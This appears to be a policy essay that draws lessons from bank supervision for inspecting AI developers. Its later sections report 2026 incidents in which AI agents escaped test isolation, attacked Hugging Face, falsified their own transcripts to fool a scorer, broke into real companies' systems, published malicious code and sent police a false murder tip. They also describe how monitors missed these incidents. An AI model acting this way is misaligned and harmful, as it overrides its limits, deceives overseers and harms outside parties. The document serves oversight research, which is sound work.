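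The review mainly blamed SVB's directors and managers. It also blamed supervisors for underestimating the bank's weaknesses and responding slowly to the ones they found, and it blamed changes in policy. In 2018 the Board raised the size threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Planned supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. The reviewers found no formal policy requiring this and said the effect on SVB was hard to judge.

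More access would have done little to speed this up. An inspector at a frontier developer could face similar delays. If an internal test showed that a new model sometimes deceives its users, there would always be another test a few weeks away, and it would be reasonable to wait for the result. To limit the delay, the inspector and developer could agree before testing begins on which results would lead to which restrictions and how long to wait for more evidence. SVB's supervisors had at least one rule of this kind, the 30-day liquidity requirement. The reviewers thought SVB was apparently violating it and that supervisors should have ordered the bank to act immediately.

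### How quickly examination ratings go stale

One bank's failure can't show how much examination usually adds to routine reports. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared the two in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995) and again in *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998). US examiners give each bank a CAMEL rating based on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. In 1996 regulators added an S for sensitivity to market risk, which includes interest-rate risk like SVB's.

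Cole and Gunther tested whether the ratings or a statistical model using publicly available accounting data better distinguished banks that later failed from banks that survived. The ratings began to lose their value after two quarters, and by the third quarter the model tended to be more accurate. The model had the advantage of producing a new estimate for every bank every quarter, while a rating stayed the same until the next examination. Cole and Gunther concluded that supervisors should use both.

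Examiners may still learn things that a model can't work out from accounts. Their ratings held up well while they were fresh, and the study used only the rating to measure what an examiner knew, though a single score leaves out much of what examiners learn. Ratings can also stay in place long after the work behind them was done. The ratings SVB received in May 2021 drew on examination work from the autumn of 2020, and most of them stood until August 2022, while the bank grew enormously.

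In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) tested whether confidential supervisory assessments, bond ratings and share-market indicators helped predict later changes in the condition of large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had information that would have improved the other's forecasts. Overall, supervisors were less accurate than the stock and bond markets except when their assessment came from a recent on-site inspection, so their private information was valuable but soon went out of date.

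Neither study shows how long inspection findings at AI companies would stay accurate. Six months might be far too long to rely on a finding about a model that engineers retrain every few weeks, but reasonable for a finding that the board never sees incident reports. Inspectors should record the test date and the checkpoint date with any finding about a model, so that readers can tell whether the finding still describes the model in use.

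### When the examiners left

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and traditionally lend for housing. In the 1980s, a federal office that supervised them moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision department, 37 left rather than relocate, and most of those who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. In 1986 Washington sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks.

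The move was a kind of accident that economists like, because officials had not withdrawn examiners from thrifts they considered safe. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared the affected thrifts with thrifts in other districts that had to follow the same rules. This is a difference-in-differences design, which estimates the effect as

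(change among affected thrifts) − (change among other thrifts)

so that trends common to both groups cancel out. The thrifts with less oversight made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed. Their failures also cost more, in part because officials took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, the working-paper version by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), reports that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived. This timing makes supervision a more convincing explanation than a permanent difference between the districts. It is not conclusive, because oil prices also collapsed in 1986 and the district included Texas. Still, the study is probably the best evidence that rules are less effective when nobody visits firms to check whether they follow them. It cannot separate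 the value of examiners' access from that of their powers, because the thrifts lost both at once.

### Losses that inspections bring out

Banks have a reason to delay reporting that a loan has gone bad, because reporting it reduces their profits and capital. A bank can lend a struggling borrower enough to keep up its payments, so that the old loan still looks healthy. People call this evergreening, or zombie lending if the borrower would otherwise be out of business. It is hard to spot in summary reports because the bank decides which loans to report as bad.

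*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) studies unexpected inspections of Italian banks chosen almost at random. The near-random choice matters because regulators usually inspect the banks they are worried about, so finding more bad loans at inspected banks might only mean that the regulators chose well. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning that the borrower was no longer paying as agreed. The researchers infer that banks tend to misreport losses unless somebody checks. Lending fell temporarily after inspections, but they find that the wider economy gained.

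Inspectors examined the loan books of several Portuguese banks in 2012 and 2013. Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, combined three comparisons: inspected banks against others, lending before the inspections against lending after, and zombie firms against healthier ones. An inspected bank became 20 per cent less likely to refinance a zombie firm, and firms that lost their refinancing soon defaulted. Once a bank has had to recognise the loss, it gains little by refinancing the firm.

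In an earlier version of the same study, Degryse, Bonfim and colleagues also report that banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had looked at. If AI developers behaved the same way, inspecting only their public models would change little about the models their staff use internally.

The effects also do not always last. *Stressed Banks* reports that when the European Central Bank reviewed the assets of a large group of banks, the banks sold riskier securities after the review was announced and bought them back once it was over, although they did not return to riskier lending. A continuing right to inspect would make it harder for a company to wait out a review, provided inspectors used that right at times the company could not predict.

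Some of this work can be done off site. Brazil's central bank used software to analyse banks' data and then followed up with them. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, found that the banks then revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak firms. But visits may have a longer effect. Demartis (2026) studied commercial property loans at large euro-area banks between 2020 and 2024, comparing on-site inspections with lighter off-site reviews. Both led banks to set aside more money against losses. The increase persisted after inspections but soon faded after off-site reviews, although those reviews could reach many more banks.

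### How far the studies apply to AI

Together, the studies are good evidence that inspection uncovers losses that banks under-report. Inspection also seems to make banks more cautious, at least in the areas they expect an inspector to examine. An AI developer could be tempted to understate its problems for much the same reasons, since calling an incident minor may help it avoid a delayed release or an awkward conversation with the government.

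An inspector could copy the Italian approach by picking incidents at random and classifying them again from the original logs, but disagreements with the company may be harder to settle than in banking. When a bank and an examiner disagree about whether a borrower is sound, they can usually tell who was right from the borrower's payments within a year or two. There may never be a comparable fact to settle whether a model deliberately broke a rule or misunderstood it. Repeating the test can help, but the model's awareness that it is being tested may distort the result.

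It would also be hard to find out whether AI inspection works. Suppose that removing examiners raises the share of thrifts that fail within five years from 10 to 20 per cent. Among 500 thrifts, that would mean 50 more failures, which economists could easily detect. Among eight frontier developers, it would mean less than one extra failure on average, and there is no agreed definition of failure for a developer. Researchers could instead measure smaller things, such as how often inspectors change an incident's classification, or whether companies report more near misses after a visit. These measures would show whether inspection improves the records, but not whether it prevents disasters.

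### The objection that examination turns into paperwork

Jeremy Newell, a bank lawyer and senior fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, told Congress in May 2023 that the Barr report had misdiagnosed the problem. He said SVB's supervisors were assertive enough but focused on the wrong things. *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023) sorts the 31 open findings by subject.

| Subject | Open findings |
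|---|---|
| Information technology and security | 13 |
| Liquidity risk | 6 |
| Lending and credit risk | 3 |
| Governance, audit and general risk management | 3 |
| Outside vendors | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

A manager working through this list could have spent most of the year on computer systems. Newell complained that the due dates seemed to reflect how long each problem would take to fix rather than how much it mattered. He argued that even in the findings on liquidity and interest rates, examiners mostly told SVB to measure its risks better, not to reduce them. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve had published only the examination papers relevant to the failure, so outsiders could not tell how much time examiners spent on everything else.

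Counting findings is a crude way to measure attention, since one finding on liquidity may take more work than five on passwords. Poor security can also be a serious danger to a bank, even if it didn't cause SVB's failure. But Newell's complaint has support from within the Federal Reserve. He cites a 2009 report for the New York Reserve Bank on lessons from the financial crisis, which recommended spending less time on banks' systems and more on the risks themselves. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that examiners should have looked closely at SVB's interest-rate risk. Federal Reserve OIG (2023) proposed, among other remedies, reminding examiners to read the reports of their colleagues who monitor emerging risks.

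The Federal Reserve has since moved much closer to Newell's position. In an October 2025 memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) instructed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said in the Federal Reserve's (2025) announcement that the aim was to sharpen supervisors' focus, not to narrow it.

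Guynn and Williams (2026) issued a new version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, in April 2026. It tightened the standards for issuing findings and starting enforcement actions, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed Issues Updated Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that examiners must also make sure their written criticisms don't differ materially from what they told the bank at the final meeting. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, concluded in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the changes on balance favoured the banks. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), is dated 24 September.

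The main counterargument is in the Federal Reserve's Barr report. Its *Key Takeaways* argues that an earlier effort to reduce the burden on banks and demand more proof from supervisors had made staff slower to act and reluctant to escalate. If so, stricter standards for findings could bring back the same delays. A supervisor who must show that a risk is material before criticising it may have to wait until the losses are visible, which at SVB would have been very late.

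The liquidity findings of 2021 also make a stronger case for attention to process than Newell allows. Supervisors told SVB to fix a stress test, and this procedural change revealed that the bank was billions of dollars short. The supervisors then mistakenly continued to treat liquidity as satisfactory. Newell also faults them for not enforcing the liquidity rules, so he and the reviewers largely agree on this point.

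An AI inspector could not simply follow the Federal Reserve's instruction to put material risk ahead of process. A bank examiner can estimate in dollars what a rise in interest rates would cost, but nobody can yet put a comparable figure on a model's tendency to deceive. Much of the available evidence concerns process, such as how testers tried to draw out a dangerous skill or how much of an agent's activity is monitored. Inspectors would still need to avoid collecting documents for their own sake. If a policy requires human review of an agent's riskiest actions, for example, an inspector would read it mainly in order to sample those actions and check whether anyone reviewed them.

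## Incident records: the outside investigation at OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers studied an incident at OpenAI that the company had missed for at least a week. They had much less access than a bank examiner can demand, and they published an unusually frank account of what they could and couldn't see.

The incident took place during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them got past these restrictions and communicated with each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its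 own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week had passed by then since the incident began.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies soon wanted to know more. OpenAI promised a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, followed by a public technical report. It also asked two outside groups to study how the agents had behaved: METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

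### Two days that became six

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a visit that was planned for two days but took six. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first sets of records had too many gaps.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. The full archive of messages arrived late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
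| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with time to study the messages | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Which agents organised the work, and that some agents had falsified records |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. That was a sensible way to find the most dramatic transcripts, but a poor way to learn what else had happened. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set. OpenAI said it would take a long time to assemble, so the investigators continued with the transcripts they had, on the understanding that they would describe the gaps. OpenAI provided the broader set only after both sides had measured how much was missing. If the visit had ended on schedule, the investigators would not have found the falsified records.

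By the end of the investigation, the outside investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and the transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought. The investigators had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records were from 7 July or later. The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its plans for remediation. The investigators had seven questions to answer, on matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. That was a fair question, since many of the tasks turned out to be impossible and this pushed agents towards cheating.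 But the agreement excluded the question of how training had made the agents so ready to cheat.

METR had recently published its own list of what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. The team at OpenAI got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts, but no training data. It could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but had no direct access. It also couldn't query the main model, an unreleased research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a model that had just attacked another company was reasonable, but it meant the investigators couldn't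 check whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it.

The outside investigators could publish the general terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. One noted cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

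### What the raw reasoning added

Network logs can show that an agent entered a system it should not have entered, but they rarely show why. In this case, the transcripts changed the explanation of the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact. But the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

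How to prevent this depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were after the answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. But if they were trying to deceive whoever graded them, they might also do so in a test with no answers to steal.

The transcripts also showed that many agents understood they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. An inspector with only a count of blocked connections could not have learned any of this. Written reasoning can leave things out, so it doesn't prove why an agent acted, but these agents were often remarkably explicit.

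### Finding out how much was missing

Unlike a bank's double-entry accounts, an AI developer's activity log usually has no matching record to check it against. This incident happened to produce one, because the agents' messages and transcripts separately recorded the same events. Every message should correspond to an action in the sending agent's transcript.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the sender for three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with roughly 300 messages about the attack and found the sender for 25 per cent. After allowing for searches that missed a sender who was in the transcripts, the first set of transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

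With the larger set, the search traced 93 of 100 messages to an exact action. It linked another six to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the remaining one. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the true share traceable to an exact action probably lies between about 86 and 97 per cent. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity. The rest was missing partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, erasing recent history, and partly because some transcripts broke off early.

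The check can reveal missing activity only by agents that sent messages, so an agent that worked alone and left no transcript would be absent from both records. The agents also had other channels, though the investigators think those carried a small share of the traffic.

Hugging Face had a third record. The Decoder reports that the company's forensic analysis identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in, which led the two companies to realise they were probably investigating the same event. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, no outsider would have had logs to compare.

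### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. Every example the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot. They looked for subtler or larger falsification and found none, but they point out that a successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript.

The figure of 96 is more likely to be too low than too high. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The investigators found them on the third visit, when they followed up on the early search's results and searched specifically for tampering. Even the tampering search missed at least one agent that they knew had falsified an entry.

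In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents always aimed to deceive the automated scorer and showed little interest in fooling people. They also didn't try to disguise their chains of thought, which is largely why the investigators could tell what they were trying to do. This is possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the models have had little reason to be careful about what they write there. An inspector relying on transcripts would want to know whether that policy was still in force.

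The 7 per cent is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, so the share of false entries is far smaller. But an inspector reading a transcript for the first time can't tell which entries to trust. It would be safer to ask which copy of the log the agents couldn't reach, and to compare the transcript with that copy. That became harder after 13 July, because the agents got deeper into OpenAI's own infrastructure before the company collected the message archive on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the archive, but could not rule it out.

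### Seventy years of reading

Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, most of which ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at two million tokens each, the transcripts would take 130,000 hours to read, or more than 70 years of full-time work.

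The investigators used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. METR took no fee, but OpenAI provided computing credit. The team used about $400,000 of it, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a strange choice of assistant because it had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because other agents had approved the plan. Another missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and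 the investigators didn't notice for some time. They saw no clear case of the model lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

The AI readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran out of time to review some of it, including most of the results of their final search for agents evading security checks. An inspector could have the same problem with a very capable monitoring system if it sends more reports than anyone reads.

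Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argued that countering rogue AI with more AI had failed a real-world test. That seems too strong a verdict on the investigation. The investigators say they could not have done comparable work in the time without AI help, and AI searches did eventually find the falsified entries. But the case suggests using at least two unrelated models, preferably from different developers, and having people read the passages on which the models disagree.

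### OpenAI's account of the same events

The investigators and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI had reviewed drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's. The two reports agree on much of what happened, but they differ in what they cover and appear to disagree on one point.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 7 to 13 July | April to late July |
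| Reason for the attack | To learn how to fool the scorer | To find solutions to the test |
| Altered records | Some entries in about 7 per cent of transcripts were false | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Deceiving people | Rare and weak signs | Little evidence |
| Missed warnings | Out of scope | Several, from May onwards |
| Role of training | Out of scope | Cheating and unauthorised probing increased during training |

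The disagreement about altered records may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's graders and monitors might read a different log from the one in the transcripts, or they might have enough other information to recognize a false entry. An inspector could find out by choosing ten of the 96 transcripts and asking for the monitor's record of the same moments. The investigators had no mandate to check OpenAI's report, so the public has two untested statements that are hard to reconcile.

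Of the two reports, only OpenAI's examined the warnings the company had missed. It disclosed that in late May an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI paused some tests, repaired the system and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

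An inspector could usefully test other claims in the report. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also says that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test by more than a hundredfold. The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not check how far this applied to it.

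OpenAI's report also had more basic omissions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it left out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the examples of their messages that OpenAI staff had already shown at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face's report on the break-in was shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

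### Whether the terms were acceptable

Many readers thought OpenAI had kept too much control. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader called the team far too small and its questions far too narrow. The same reader objected to using GPT-5.6 to evaluate similar models, since the method would fail completely if the models were colluding. Another said that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite METR again. That reader wanted a law compelling access after serious incidents, similar to the access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes.

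A third critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that the agents' coordination had begun before the period they could study. The investigators replied that root causes were outside the scope. Withdrawing would have put pressure on OpenAI, but it might also have left the public with only OpenAI's report, in which case nobody outside the company would have known about the falsified transcripts.

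The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and OpenAI's cooperation partly supports that description. OpenAI could have stopped after two days if it had only wanted good publicity, but it gave them much more than it had first agreed to. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still going on, and it helped measure how incomplete its first selection had been.

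But the investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is critical of what the agents did, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical without this concern. A legal right to enter would remove the worry about invitations, although Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had such a right and still hesitated to criticise.

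### What an inspector on site could have had

An inspector with standing access would not have had to wait for Hugging Face to discover the break-in. The incident records would have included the 27 June alert and the advice to let the run continue, either the same day or soon after. By 5 July, they would have included a much more serious entry about agents with administrator-level control of an internal system. The inspector could have asked what the agents had been saying to each other, and who had judged it safe to restart on 7 July.

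An inspector would also have had better evidence. OpenAI had preserved the storage of the compromised system, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the repair. An inspector could have asked for the rest while the staff still remembered what they had seen. The main model was still running, so the inspector could have had someone test it under different instructions. The inspector would not have needed to negotiate dates, questions or the number of quotations before starting work.

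Full access would not have guaranteed that anyone understood the records. OpenAI's responders had the June alert and the technical knowledge to trace it to the right test, but they still thought the run could continue. An inspector might well have agreed. Access also can't recover activity that a reset erased or show which log entries are false, and the transcripts would still have been far too long for a person to read.

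The attack began on Saturday, 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running their first commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An inspector who came in on Monday to read the logs would have been too late to prevent it.

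## Near-miss records: Anthropic's reports of unintended model actions

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. On 23 July its staff began reviewing old transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and within a day they found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into another organisation's systems. Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them at the time. It later found a fourth break-in and, by October, a number of much less serious events.

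### Three break-ins, then a fourth

All three cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the models attacked real systems.

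Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued after recognising that the company was probably real. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. An unreleased research model got into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

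The review covered 141,006 test runs. To save time, Anthropic had AI agents search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million selected. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

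### The false tip

Anthropic then looked for milder cases. It published some on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a restriction or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

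In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

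The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later (ten according to Anthropic's own report, which gives the date as 8 October). The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

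The model sent the tip five days before the July review began, but the review couldn't have found it because it covered cybersecurity tests in which the internet was supposed to be off. The model sent the tip during a different kind of test, in which the internet was deliberately on. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this sort of behaviour.

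| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery | Whether any other system reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | Gathering transcripts for METR | None reported |
| Three other break-ins | The earliest in April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | PyPI's security systems removed the malicious software after about an hour |
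| False tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | A wider review of transcripts | The police website marked the tip as spam |

PyPI and the police website both recorded suspicious activity, but their operators could not have known that an AI model in a test at Anthropic was responsible. Anthropic had the transcripts, but nobody had read them closely enough. An inspector who checked Anthropic's incident log in June would have found none of the break-ins that had already happened.

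The inspector would have learned more by asking how Anthropic monitored its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, some of them in real time, but generally ran only an automated check on a sample of transcripts afterwards. This limited monitoring was the main weakness, and staff could have explained it at any time in the spring.

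### What a near-miss record should contain

The break-ins were incidents, since the models took unauthorised actions against real organisations. The false tip is better described as a near miss because it did only trivial harm, though someone could reasonably put it in either category. An inspector should therefore see both lists. A useful entry for the tip might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
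|---|---|
| What happened | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about an unsolved murder |
| How Anthropic detected it | A retrospective review of transcripts |
| What stopped it | The police website marked it as spam. No safeguard at Anthropic intervened |
| Severity had nothing stopped it | Detectives might have wasted time on a false lead, though the model left no name or contact details |
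| Time to detection | 72 days, plus nine more before the police knew |
| Fix | No live internet access in internal evaluations until new monitoring proves reliable |

It is easy to record the wrong reason that an event stopped. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to end its attack. Its researchers later restarted the model from various points in the same transcript, and in most of these reruns it kept attacking. Anthropic now says the good outcome may have been luck. A record that credited the model's judgement would have falsely reassured an inspector about what the model would do next time.

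Estimating how bad an event could have been takes some guesswork. The software on PyPI ran on 15 systems in about an hour. At that rate it would have reached about 360 in a day. The rate would probably have fallen, though, because some of the early downloads came from automated scanners. Even a rough estimate helps an inspector decide which of 50 minor entries to read first.

Records also need to show how the company's view of an event changed. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and were biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. If the company overwrites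 its first classifications, an inspector can't see how often they turn out to be too mild.

### When a low count is good news

A developer that reports two near misses in a quarter may have very safe models or very poor monitoring. To interpret the count, inspectors would need to know at least how many runs it came from. The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported trouble in its own tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately switched on internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests were too different for a fair comparison, but a report that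 listed only the number of bad runs, six and nine, would make them look about equally worrying.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, pointed out that the October report doesn't include the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs with a problem. Readers therefore can't tell whether the false tip was an isolated event or one of hundreds.

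An inspector would also want to know the detection rate, the share of real problems that the company's monitors catch. A developer can estimate it by running known bad transcripts through its monitors. Suppose two developers each log two near misses, and each tests its monitors on 50 such transcripts. If the first developer's monitors catch 45, its detection rate is about 90 per cent and the true number of near misses is probably close to two. If the second developer's monitors catch five, its rate is about 10 per cent and the best estimate of the true number is 20. These estimates are rough with such small numbers, and they will be too optimistic if the test transcripts are easier to spot than real problems.

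Anthropic similarly ran its monitors on the incidents it already knew about. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But one set of monitors, which check transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, the case that worried Anthropic most. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A developer that relied on those monitors could have had a log that showed no incidents.

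It also helps to know how long each event took to detect and how it was discovered. If a company's own monitors find nearly everything within hours, a low count is fairly reassuring. If discoveries come months late, or because another company had a similar problem, there are probably more events still undiscovered. A count may also rise because the company has improved its monitoring, so an inspector shouldn't treat every increase as bad news, which would teach the developer not to look for events.

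### Reading the log or sampling the activity

An inspector who doesn't trust the log can read a random sample of transcripts instead. If a share p of all transcripts show a problem, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one transcript in 10,000 shows a problem, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095

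If a problem occurs in one of every 10,000 transcripts, an inspector needs to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. That number is roughly three divided by the problem's rate. Conversely, if an inspector reads 30,000 transcripts and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000, so a million transcripts could still contain up to 100 problems.

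A reader who spots only 80 per cent of problems, rather than all of them as assumed above, needs about 37,500 transcripts. If the reader also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 300 false alarms and about three real cases, and someone has to check them all. The outside investigators at OpenAI spent about $300 per transcript on AI assistance. At that price, 30,000 transcripts would cost $9 million, although the investigators' transcripts were unusually long and a first pass could be much cheaper.

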